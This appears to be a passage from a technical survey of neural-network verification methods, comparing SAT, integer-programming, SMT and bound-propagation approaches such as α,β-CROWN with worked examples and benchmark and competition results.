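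The clause encodings were large for such small networks. They averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 12 million clauses.

#### Native constraints against the other logical encodings

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided this growth by adding native cardinality constraints to the SAT solver MiniSat. They called the result MiniSatCS. The table shows the average solving time in seconds over 40 MNIST images for three of their convolutional networks:

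| Network | Native (MiniSatCS) | Pseudo-Boolean (RoundingSat) | SMT (Z3) | Clauses (MiniSat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 2.249 |
| Large, ordinary training | 0.664 | 33.9 | 146.6 | 225.9 |
| Large, trained on attacks | 0.005 | 0.088 | 0.530 | 0.242 |

MiniSatCS was fastest in every comparison, though its lead varied a lot. The smallest was a factor of 1.35, over RoundingSat on a CIFAR-10 network.

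Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) later built native constraints into a more advanced SAT solver, CryptoMiniSat, and had it produce proofs that a separate program can check. Their benchmark has 960 robustness queries, of which 125 are "unsat" and therefore need a proof. With a limit of 500 seconds, the three encodings gave these results on the 125:

| Encoding | Solver | Solved | Solved, with proof checked |
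|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| Pseudo-Boolean | RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| Native | CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |

The native solver was on average 26 times faster than CaDiCaL and 3 times faster than RoundingSat on the queries that both solvers in each comparison settled. When it did not produce proofs, it settled all 960 queries in at most 75 seconds each. MiniSatCS also settled them all, but took up to 309 seconds per query.

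The logical encodings rank in nearly the same order in both studies, although the studies used different networks and mostly different solvers. This agreement is good evidence that a solver should treat the counting constraint as a single constraint instead of splitting it up.

#### Networks trained for the solver

Training can matter even more than the encoding. Jia and Rinard compared two ways of removing weights from a small MNIST network. Both removed just over 80% of the weights, but one left the first layer dense while the other thinned all the layers about equally. Solving took an average of 756 seconds for the network with the dense first layer and 0.002 seconds for the other, and the two had almost the same test accuracy.

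They also penalised high thresholds during training, because the solver can often determine a low-threshold neuron's output from only a few of its inputs. On a large MNIST network, this reduced the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the solving time from over 2,400 seconds to 0.005 seconds. Test accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. The drop was much larger on CIFAR-10, from 54% to 35%.

Jia and Rinard then compared their system with published MILP results for real-valued networks of the same layout and found it 338 to 2,441 times faster. Most of the MILP time went into preparing the problem, which includes bounding the neurons for each image. The two systems differ in model as well as solver, so the comparison does not show that SAT is faster than MILP on the same problem. The binarized networks were also less accurate. In the CIFAR-10 test that allowed changes of up to 2/255, the large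 binarized network classified 47% of unmodified images correctly, and the solver proved it robust on 30% of images. The figures for the real-valued network were 61% and 41%.

The exact results also show how weak attacks can be on these networks. A step function from 0 to 1 has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient-based attacks must use an approximate slope. On one small MNIST network, an attack with 100 iterations left 81% of images correctly classified, but only 66% were robust.

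### What an integer program gains by stopping early

Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, improved the integer-programming approach and measured how much harder it is to find the exact worst case than to reach only a verdict. They used nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers, limited the total change across all pixels, and gave the solver an hour per query.

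Their first improvement was to let the solver choose the wrong label within a single problem, instead of solving a separate problem for each of the nine wrong labels. This made verification 3.3 to 6.5 times faster, depending on the network. The speedup supports combining a property's conditions into one query, at least for this kind of solver.

Kim and Luedtke then looked for facts about each layer before starting the main search. Some neurons always output the same value over the allowed inputs, so the solver can fix their values. Some pairs of neurons can never both output 1, which gives the constraint x_i + x_k ≤ 1. They found such pairs by solving small optimization problems on one layer, not by learning from conflicts.

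The table gives results for 445 queries. "Verdict" means the solver stopped once it had determined the sign of the worst case, and "optimum" means it continued to the exact value. Times are geometric means in seconds.

| Version | Solved, verdict | Solved, optimum | Time, verdict | Time, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single problem | 376 | 347 | 212 | 298 |
| With single-neuron cuts | 370 | 347 | 259 | 352 |
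| With fixed neurons | 388 | 359 | 41 | 63 |
| With fixed neurons and pairs | 431 | 406 | 25.5 | 36.7 |

Stopping early saved between 26% and 35% of the time and settled 23 to 29 more queries. The formulation mattered far more, since the best version found the exact optimum much faster than the basic version reached a verdict. Kim and Luedtke chose the allowed changes with a search that concentrates on hard cases, so early stopping may save more on properties with large margins.

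The single-neuron cuts did not help here, although similar ones gave Anderson and colleagues large speedups on ReLU networks. The constraints on pairs of neurons helped because they describe how neurons in the same layer depend on each other. With fixed neurons and pairs, the average search tree shrank from about 9,200 nodes to 7.

Integer programming may therefore compare better with SAT than it did in 2018, but Kim and Luedtke did not test the two against each other. They chose integer programming partly because small changes to the model let it limit the largest pixel change, the sum of the changes or the straight-line distance. The SAT studies they cite mostly limit the largest change.

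### Counting the counterexamples

For binarized networks, we can also ask how many of the allowed inputs are counterexamples. The verdict is "sat" whether a network fails on three inputs in a region or on half of them, and the worst output may also be the same in both cases.

Yang and colleagues estimate the number of solutions by adding random constraints, each of which removes about half of those remaining. Once few enough are left, the solver lists them all. If it finds n solutions after adding m constraints, the estimate is n × 2^m. With their settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80% probability.

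They produced estimates with checked certificates for 827 of the 960 queries, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each tool. The same method using clauses did so for 41. The clause version's certificates are very large because they have to record a value for every extra counting variable.

### Quantized networks

A quantized network stores each number in only a few bits, often eight. It is usually more accurate than a binarized network and needs much less computing power than one that uses ordinary floating-point numbers, but its rounding can change whether a property holds.

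Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give the example

f(x1, x2) = max(2·x1 − 3·x2, 0) + max(x1 + 4·x2, 0)

with the requirement that f be at least 2.7. At the input (0.749, 0.498), exact arithmetic gives 0.004 + 2.741 = 2.745, which is acceptable. With six bits after the binary point, the inputs round down to 47/64 and 31/64. The two neurons then output 1/64 and 171/64, which add up to about 2.69, and the requirement fails. A verifier that assumes real numbers would miss this.

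One solution is a bit-vector encoding, which represents each number as a fixed-length row of true-or-false variables and describes the arithmetic as a digital circuit would perform it. Rounding and overflow then behave as they do on the device. However, the encoding is large because every addition and multiplication becomes many logical constraints.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proposes three ways to shrink these encodings. First, the encoding can leave out any cases of an activation function that interval analysis rules out. There are usually three cases per neuron, because quantized activations usually have an upper limit as well as a lower one. Second, the same analysis shows how many bits each number needs. For example, a sum that always lies between 0 and 100 needs seven bits instead of 32. Third, the encoding can eliminate sub-expressions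 from the weighted sums.

Sena and colleagues analyze the code that runs the network instead of a mathematical description of it. They state the allowed inputs as assumptions and the property as an assertion, then use existing software-verification tools to look for a run that violates the assertion. They replace curved activation functions with lookup tables, which is possible because a quantized input can take only a limited number of values. Their method verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour.

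Integer linear constraints are another option. If a network divides a whole number v by 16 and rounds down to get q, the constraints

16q ≤ v and v ≤ 16q + 15

describe this exactly when q is a whole number. Sun (2022), in *QVIP*, encodes entire quantized networks as integer linear constraints and reports solving times about 100 times shorter than those of earlier methods. The encoding is sound and complete, and it can also find the largest radius within which a network is robust.

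*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains that quantization makes the number of possible inputs finite but does not make verification easier in the worst case. For example, there are 256^784 possible images with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels. Henzinger and colleagues had earlier found evidence that verification may be even harder for quantized networks than for networks that use real numbers. Their result suggests that it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

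### Decision-tree ensembles

A decision tree compares one input feature with a threshold at each branching point until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score. An ensemble adds the scores from many trees. Each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, so finding the worst case means choosing one leaf from every tree to give the worst total score, with the requirement that all the chosen boxes share a point. Checking the boxes in pairs is enough, because axis-aligned boxes all share a point whenever every pair of them overlaps.

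Take three small trees with inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose the property is that the total score is above zero:

| Tree | Test | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 < 0.5 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | x1 < 0.6 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | x2 < 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

In a CP model, each tree has one variable whose domain is that tree's leaves, and a violation requires a total score of zero or less. If tree 2 scored 4, the total would be at least 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so the solver removes that leaf. Tree 2 must then score −1, which requires x1 ≥ 0.6. This rules out the −2 leaf of tree 1, so tree 1 scores 3 and the total is at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. No violation is possible, and the solver has again proved the property without branching.

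An exact method based on MILP uses a variable for each test, equal to 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. If p1, p2 and p3 represent the three tests, the total score is

1 − 5·p1 + 5·p2 + 2·p3

Any x1 below 0.5 is also below 0.6, so the model includes the constraint p1 ≤ p2, which makes the minimum 1. Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf, linked to the tests on the path to it, but they don't need big-M constants. The number of binary variables grows with the number of different tests and leaves, so large ensembles can still take a long time to solve.

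A faster bounding method finds the lowest reachable score of each tree separately and adds these scores. Here it gives −2 − 1 − 1 = −4, a valid lower bound but too low to prove the property, because no input reaches the lowest leaves of trees 1 and 2 together. The method can tighten the bound by merging trees into groups and finding the exact minimum of each group. Trees 1 and 2 together score at least 2, and adding the −1 from tree 3 gives the true minimum of 1. Larger groups give tighter bounds, but each added tree multiplies the number of leaf combinations. Ten trees with eight leaves each have about a billion combinations before the method removes the impossible ones.

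## Branch and bound with fast bound propagation

A MILP solver solves a linear program at every node of its search tree, which takes too long on large networks. Specialised verifiers also use a search tree but replace the linear program with a much faster calculation, so they can examine thousands of subproblems per second. The best known, α,β-CROWN, came first in the 2026 competition.

### The algorithm

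Bunel and colleagues give a generic branch-and-bound algorithm for finding the minimum of f. The program keeps a list of open subproblems, each with a lower bound on f, and records the lowest output found so far. This best known value starts at infinity. The program then repeats five steps:

1. **Pick** a subproblem from the list.
2. **Split** it into smaller subproblems that together cover it.
3. **Bound** each new subproblem. A relaxation gives a lower bound on f, and running the network on any allowed input gives an upper bound on the minimum.
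4. **Prune.** Update the best known value if a run has beaten it, and discard every subproblem whose lower bound is not below that value.
5. **Stop** when the best known value and the lowest remaining bound almost agree.

Starting the best known value at zero and stopping at the first negative output turns this optimizer into a feasibility checker. If the list empties first, the property holds. Because this version accepts an output of exactly zero, several papers on the method state the property as f(x) ≥ 0 instead of f(x) > 0.

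If the property is true, the program has to discard every subproblem eventually, so the order it picks them in makes little difference. The order matters more when the property is false, because a good one can lead to a counterexample sooner. Bunel and colleagues pick the subproblem with the lowest bound.

In the running example, s = x1 + x2 lies between −4 and 4, a = max(s, 0), b = max(−s, 0) and y = −a − b. The property to prove is y > −5, but interval arithmetic gives only y ≥ −8. If the program splits on the sign of s, one half has s between 0 and 4, so a is at most 4, b is 0 and y ≥ −4. The other half gives the same bound, so one split proves the property. Splitting on the inputs x1 and x2 instead took four pieces. The linear bounds described below need no split.

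### Splitting inputs or neurons

Input splitting cuts the range of one input, usually in half. Neither piece is empty, and both are boxes, so the program can recompute every neuron's bounds from the smaller ranges. Neuron splitting fixes the phase of an unstable neuron, as MILP and SMT solvers do. This removes the relaxation error at that neuron, but some combinations of phases are impossible, and the program wastes time on them unless it detects them.

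Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five, Bunel and colleagues' best input-splitting method settled 98.4% of 188 properties with a one-hour limit per property, while Reluplex settled 79.3% with a two-hour limit. Before each split, the input-splitting method used a quickly computed bound to compare splits on every input, then chose the one that improved the lower bound most. It needed about a tenth as many subproblems as a version that always halved the longest side of the input region.

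An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so halving each input's range once would produce 2^784 pieces. On an MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs, input splitting did much worse than a MILP solver even on easy properties. Neuron splitting did better, but only with a good rule for choosing which neuron to split. Reluplex and Planet also split neurons, and neither settled any of the easy properties within 100 seconds.

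Bunel and colleagues' rule, BaBSR, uses one backward pass through the network to estimate how much fixing each neuron would improve the lower bound. With this rule, their program beat the MILP solver on easy properties but fell slightly behind on the hardest ones. The researchers suspect that the estimates become unreliable after many splits. A later rule, filtered smart branching, uses BaBSR to shortlist a few neurons and then calculates the actual bounds for each.

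Input splitting can perform poorly even when a network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built networks with 5 to 25 inputs in which the neurons of each layer were strongly correlated, so that fixing one neuron can greatly narrow the ranges of many others. The input-splitting methods did worst on these networks, and the MILP solver did best.

### CROWN: carrying a linear bound backwards

Interval arithmetic passes ranges forward from the inputs. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, instead works backwards from the output, carrying a linear formula that is always a lower bound on the output.

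Take an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output v = max(z, 0). CROWN encloses it between two lines:

- Upper line: v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
- Lower line: v ≥ αz, for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. With α = 0 the lower line is v ≥ 0, and with α = 1 it is v ≥ z. Stable neurons are linear, so they need no approximation.

Suppose the formula contains the term w·v. To get a lower bound, CROWN has to replace this term with something no larger:

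- If w is positive, it replaces v with the lower line.
- If w is negative, it replaces v with the upper line, because a larger v makes w·v smaller.

CROWN then writes each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, collects the terms, and repeats the process for that layer. When it reaches the inputs, it has a formula c·x + d. If every input can differ from x0 by at most ε, the minimum of this formula is

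c·x0 − ε·Σ|c_j| + d

because each input can independently take whichever end of its range is worse.

In the running example, both neurons have a coefficient of −1 in y = −a − b, so CROWN uses both upper lines. With l = −4 and u = 4, they are a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−s + 4)/2. Substituting them gives

y ≥ −(s + 4)/2 − (−s + 4)/2 = −4

The two s terms cancel, and CROWN proves y > −5 without a split. The linear program in the MILP section gave the same bound, but CROWN needs only substitution.

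The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must first bound every unstable neuron's input. It does this layer by layer, treating each neuron's input as a temporary output and running the same backward pass from there.

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the two lines enclosing each activation function to be parallel. Zhang and colleagues let the slopes differ in their method, CROWN, and certified distances up to 26% larger with a similar amount of computation. CROWN could handle a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. It also works with sigmoid, tanh and arctan activations, since two lines can enclose these curves too.

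### α-CROWN: tuning the lines

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some values give much better bounds than others. Suppose we add a second layer to the running example, with a neuron whose input is t = a + b − 1. The coefficients of a and b are now positive, so CROWN uses the lower lines a ≥ α1·s and b ≥ −α2·s. They give

t ≥ (α1 − α2)·s − 1 ≥ −4·|α1 − α2| − 1

If α1 = 1 and α2 = 0, the bound is −5. If the slopes are equal, it is −1, which is the true minimum.

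In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tune the slopes by gradient ascent, a method now usually called α-CROWN. The software computes the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, if α1 starts at 1 and α2 at 0, the lowest value occurs at s = −4, and the gradient is −4 for α1 and 4 for α2. A step of size 1/8 changes both slopes to 0.5 and raises the bound from −5 to −1.

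Tuned slopes can give a better bound than a linear program. The upper lines give t an upper bound of 3, so raising its lower bound from −5 to −1 shrinks that neuron's triangle from an area of 7.5 to 1.5. Every later calculation then starts from a tighter relaxation. A linear program has to fix the triangles in advance, because treating l and u as variables would make the problem nonlinear. If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program.

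But α-CROWN does not make full use of neuron splits. If the program sets a neuron to active, α-CROWN replaces its output v with z, but still minimises over all the allowed inputs, including those for which z is negative. So an input outside the branch can keep the lower bound below zero even after the program has split every neuron. Xu and colleagues prove that this makes the search incomplete. Their verifier calls a linear programming solver when it stops making progress or has too many open subproblems (the limit was 12,000 in their experiments).

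### β-CROWN: adding the splits to the formula

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, fixed this by adding the split constraints to the linear formula. Suppose the program has split on a neuron with input z(x) and is working on the branch with z(x) ≥ 0. Let L(x) be the linear lower bound on f that the backward pass gives for this branch. Then for any β ≥ 0,

minimum of f(x) over the branch ≥ minimum of L(x) − β·z(x) over all allowed x

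The bound holds because z(x) is never negative inside the branch, so L(x) − β·z(x) is at most L(x), which is at most f(x). Taking the minimum over all allowed inputs, instead of only those in the branch, cannot raise the bound. For the branch with z(x) ≤ 0, the formula adds β·z(x) instead of subtracting it.

β is a Lagrange multiplier. When β is positive, its term raises the formula at inputs outside the branch, where z(x) is negative, so these inputs are less likely to determine the minimum. A negative β could raise the formula above f inside the branch, so the bound might be false.

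For example, suppose x1 and x2 lie between −2 and 2, the backward pass gives L(x) = 2x1 + x2 + 3, and the branch requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The combined formula is

(2 − β)·x1 + (1 − β)·x2 + 3

and its minimum over the square is 3 − 2|2 − β| − 2|1 − β|.

| β | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 |

The lowest value of L(x) in the branch is 1, at (−2, 2), so all four bounds are valid. The formula does not use the split when β = 0 and cannot settle the branch, but with β = 1 it proves that f is positive there.

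In a deep network, z has not yet been written in terms of the inputs when the backward pass reaches the split neuron, so β-CROWN adds the multiplier there and continues backwards. If w is the coefficient of the neuron's output, the coefficient of its input becomes w − β in the active branch. In the inactive branch it is β, because the output is zero. Each split neuron has its own β, and gradient ascent tunes these multipliers together with the slopes.

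The software can stop tuning at any time, because the bound is still valid when β is imperfect, though looser. Wang and colleagues prove that, with fixed bounds on the neurons, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program that includes the splits.

Multipliers can also detect impossible branches. Suppose one split requires s − 1 ≥ 0 and another requires −s − 1 ≥ 0. If both have the multiplier β, they add

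−β(s − 1) − β(−s − 1) = 2β

to the formula. This grows without limit as β increases, so the bound eventually passes zero and the program discards the branch. The search is therefore complete without a linear programming solver.

### Why this suits a GPU

A backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. The subproblems share the network's weights and differ only in their bounds, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can process hundreds of them together. Xu and colleagues used batches of 200 or 400. The simplex method is much harder to run in parallel, because each step depends on the one before and different subproblems need different sequences of steps.

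Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each:

| Source of the bounds | Rule for choosing neurons | Average time | Average number of branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN | BaBSR | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | Filtered smart branching | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

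The figures in the first two rows come from earlier papers, so hardware differences may explain some of the gap. Still, with the same rule for choosing neurons, the search with linear programs explored about one branch every 2.3 seconds, while β-CROWN explored more than 2,000 per second.

Computing many quick bounds can also prove more than computing one slow, tight bound. Semidefinite relaxations are usually tighter than linear ones but slower to compute. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, a semidefinite method proved 43.4% of images robust and took over 20 hours per image. β-CROWN, run with a time limit, proved 70.5% robust and took an average of 21 seconds per image. Attacks found no counterexample for 76.5% of images, so β-CROWN left only 6% undecided.

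### Adding cutting planes

A MILP solver easily solved some queries that these verifiers could not, sometimes without any branching. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to cutting planes, extra constraints that MILP solvers use to tighten a relaxation. A cut can constrain neurons in several layers jointly, whereas CROWN approximates each neuron separately.

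GCP-CROWN gives each cut its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split. A cut may involve any neuron's input or output, or the variable between 0 and 1 that represents its phase. Again, any multiplier of zero or more gives a valid bound.

The MILP solver CPLEX generates the cuts on the CPU, with its own branching turned off. Meanwhile, the GPU starts the branch-and-bound search and adds cuts as they arrive. CPLEX generates the cuts for the original problem, so they are valid in every subproblem. The program works on the easiest subproblems first and leaves the harder ones until it has stronger cuts.

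On the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, GCP-CROWN settled all 100 properties, averaging 4 seconds and 2,581 branches per property. It was also tested on a harder set of 30 properties from the 2021 competition, for 27 of which attacks had found no counterexample. GCP-CROWN proved 23, while the best competition entries had proved 11. An ordinary MILP solver proved 15 when Zhang and colleagues gave it neuron bounds from α-CROWN, so good bounds and good cuts both contributed.

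A MILP solver may fail to produce any cuts for a large network before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoid this problem by deriving cuts from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, is a form of clause learning. If the program proves that no counterexample has both neuron 1 and neuron 3 inactive, it can add

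d1 + d3 ≥ 1

where d1 and d3 equal 1 when the neurons are active and 0 when they are inactive.

This cut is useless in the tree that produced it. If the program split on neuron 1 and then on neuron 3, every remaining subproblem already has at least one of them active. BICCOS therefore tries to strengthen the cut by removing the splits that seem to have contributed least and calculating the bound again. If making neuron 3 inactive alone rules out a counterexample, the cut becomes d3 = 1, which helps in every subproblem where neuron 3 is still undecided.

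BICCOS also starts several small trees with different first splits, because a cut from one tree can help in the others. After a short time, it keeps only the tree it has expanded most often. It explores this tree level by level, since subproblems near the top involve fewer splits and so give more general cuts.

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, using 200 queries each from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have more classes than CIFAR-10. BICCOS proved 125 CIFAR-100 queries and 140 TinyImageNet queries, compared with 119 and 135 for β-CROWN. Cuts from a MILP solver gave no improvement on either set.

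### Clipping away what is already proved

A linear bound can prove the property for part of a subproblem even if it fails for the whole. Suppose CROWN gives f(x) ≥ 2x1 + x2 + 3, with both inputs between −2 and 2. The lowest value of the formula is −3, so the subproblem stays open. But a counterexample could exist only where

2x1 + x2 + 3 ≤ 0

Since x2 is at least −2, x1 must be at most −0.5. Since x1 is at least −2, x2 must be at most 1. The program can shrink the square, which has an area of 16, to a rectangle with an area of 4.5. Like backward pruning in constraint programming, this uses the condition for a violation to remove inputs.

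Zhou, Chavez and colleagues introduced this technique in *Clip-and-Verify* (December 2025). The version in the example, relaxed clipping, replaces the input region with the smallest box that contains every point in the region that one constraint does not rule out. Recalculating the neurons' bounds over the smaller box takes little computation because the program can reuse the linear formulas it already has. For one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for passing the bounds through the whole network again.

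Complete clipping instead keeps the slanted constraint and uses it directly to tighten the bounds on selected neurons. With one constraint, the bound is a piecewise linear function of a single multiplier, so the program can find the exact maximum by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi, limited to ten simplex steps, took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy.

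The next table shows the effect on three benchmarks that use input splitting: neural controllers, ACAS Xu, and networks that perform tasks inside computer systems. Each entry gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties the verifier proved. In the relaxed version, the program clips after each split, so each half gets its own smaller box.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
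|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controllers | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, with 96% fewer for the controllers, but the extra computation sometimes took more time than it saved. Clipping proved only one additional property across the three benchmarks, so its main benefit there was speed.

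Clipping made more difference on harder control problems. The largest involved verifying a property of a system that controls a simulated quadrotor drone. The verifier timed out after three days both without clipping and with relaxed clipping, but with complete clipping it finished in 29 hours after examining about 1.5 billion subproblems.

Clipping also works with neuron splitting. If a branch requires z ≥ 0 and CROWN has a linear upper bound on z, that upper bound must also be at least zero, which gives another constraint on the inputs. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the same two image benchmarks:

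| Method | CIFAR-100 queries proved | TinyImageNet queries proved |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 119 | 135 |
| BICCOS | 121 | 138 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 131 | 144 |
| No counterexample found by attacks | 168 | 157 |

BICCOS gained less here than in its original tests. Clipping and cuts worked better together than separately, but 37 of the CIFAR-100 queries still had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

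Ladner and colleagues describe how the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN combines CROWN, tuned slopes, split multipliers and both kinds of cuts. It also uses a MILP solver for smaller networks, and the GenBaB method extends its branching to activations other than ReLU.

### Where the method breaks down

**Loose bounds in deep networks.** The range of each neuron depends on the relaxations of all earlier layers. If a range is too wide, the neuron's triangle is too large, which widens the ranges in the next layer. Tuning a separate set of slopes and multipliers for every neuron would reduce this error, but the number of variables grows with the square of both the width and the depth of the network. Zhou and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing programs therefore calculate most neuron bounds once, at the start, and tune only the output bound during the search. Any looseness in those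 first bounds affects every subproblem.

Recomputing all the bounds in each subproblem can make a verifier perform worse. Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing them tightened the output bound considerably, especially in deeper networks. But when they used linear programs to do this on an MNIST network, the verifier settled none of the easy properties within 100 seconds.

A small network can be hard to verify if many of its neurons are unstable. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons. It proved 62% of images robust, while attacks failed on 82%, so a fifth of the images remained undecided. For small networks of this type, they had already spent most of the time budget computing tighter neuron bounds with a MILP solver. On a convolutional MNIST network in the same tests, β-CROWN proved 72.7% of images robust, close to the upper limit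 of 73.2% set by attacks.

If the bounds are too loose to discard subproblems early, each additional neuron that needs splitting doubles the number of cases. β-CROWN with filtered smart branching processed about 1,800 branches per second. At that rate, an hour is enough to complete a tree only 21 splits deep. A verifier a thousand times faster could go about ten splits deeper in that hour, but a difficult image network can have hundreds of unstable neurons.

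## How the solver families compare on shared benchmarks

Most of the measurements so far come from researchers who tested their own method on networks they picked. VNN-COMP runs many verifiers on the same queries, and Ladner and colleagues report the results for 2026. But the competition compares finished programs, and most of the strong ones mix several solver families, so we can't rank MILP, SMT and branch and bound directly from the scores.

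### How the competition works

Research teams propose benchmarks, which are sets of related queries with a time limit for each query. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the extended track had six more with 245 queries.

The organisers run every program themselves, using settings that each team supplies. Each team chooses one of three cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU but only 8 or 32 cores.

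A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Speed doesn't matter as long as the program finishes within the limit. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best program gets 100, and they count a negative total as zero. They then add up the results across benchmarks. The maximum for the regular track is 2,400.

This scaling gives each benchmark the same weight, so a query counts for more in a small benchmark than in a large one. One benchmark on control systems has 12 queries, while safeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers, has 1,080, so a query in the first counts 90 times as much as a query in the second. Raw counts of solved queries instead give larger benchmarks more weight, and safeNLP alone makes up almost a third of the track.

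### The 2026 results

Thirteen verifiers entered. The table shows the first seven and SuperSimple, a baseline that came ninth.

| Verifier | Score | Queries settled | Sat | Unsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 963 | 1,028 |
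| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 898 | 878 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,022 | 1,026 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries and had the best or joint best score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It settled every query on 13 of them, so those benchmarks no longer tell us much about the leading programs. Of the 209 queries it left open, 190 belong to just five benchmarks, all of them image classifiers. α,β-CROWN also came first in the extended track, with full points on all 245 queries.

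The organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 94 wrong answers on two benchmarks, which reduced its score on both to zero. If it had returned "unknown" for those queries, it would have scored about 1,866 and taken third place from PyRAT.

The total score also depends heavily on how many kinds of network a program supports. Bright supports only ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. It entered 11 benchmarks and averaged 91 points on them. PyRAT averaged 76 points but entered all 24, and finished four places higher.

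### How far a simple baseline gets

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple to find out how many of the queries are easy. It runs a gradient-based attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without branching if none settles the query.

SuperSimple settled 1,551 queries, or 46% of the track. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but 27% as many proofs. On one benchmark of malware classifiers, it settled 149 of 150 queries, more than Vibecheck. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, it proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139, respectively.

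Most counterexamples in the competition are therefore easy to find, and a good verifier differs from a basic one mainly in what it can prove. It is harder to say how much of that difference comes from branching, because SuperSimple ran on the machine without a GPU and may have run out of time on some queries that bounds alone could have settled.

### Comparison with 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven verifiers on 16 regular benchmarks. The two totals have different maximums, so the table also gives each score as a share of its maximum. The table uses the 2025 scores that allow no numerical tolerance when checking a counterexample.

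| Verifier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 (98%) | 2,344.0 (98%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 (89%) | 1,725.5 (72%) |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 (77%) | 1,813.6 (76%) |
| CORA | 987.2 (62%) | 1,055.5 (44%) |
| NNV | 796.4 (50%) | 1,149.5 (48%) |
| nnenum | 740.3 (46%) | 489.3 (20%) |
| SobolBox | 593.3 (37%) | 450.8 (19%) |

In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 queries (1,082 sat and 1,493 unsat), NeuralSAT 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. The higher counts in 2026 don't measure how much the programs improved, because the regular track had eight more benchmarks. A program's share can fall because it got worse, because the new benchmarks suit it less well, or because the best score on a benchmark went up. Both years' reports suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

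### What the ranking says about formulations

Both reports conclude that the best programs use linear bound propagation on a GPU inside a branch-and-bound search. The evidence for this is strong, but it doesn't show that the other formulations are worse.

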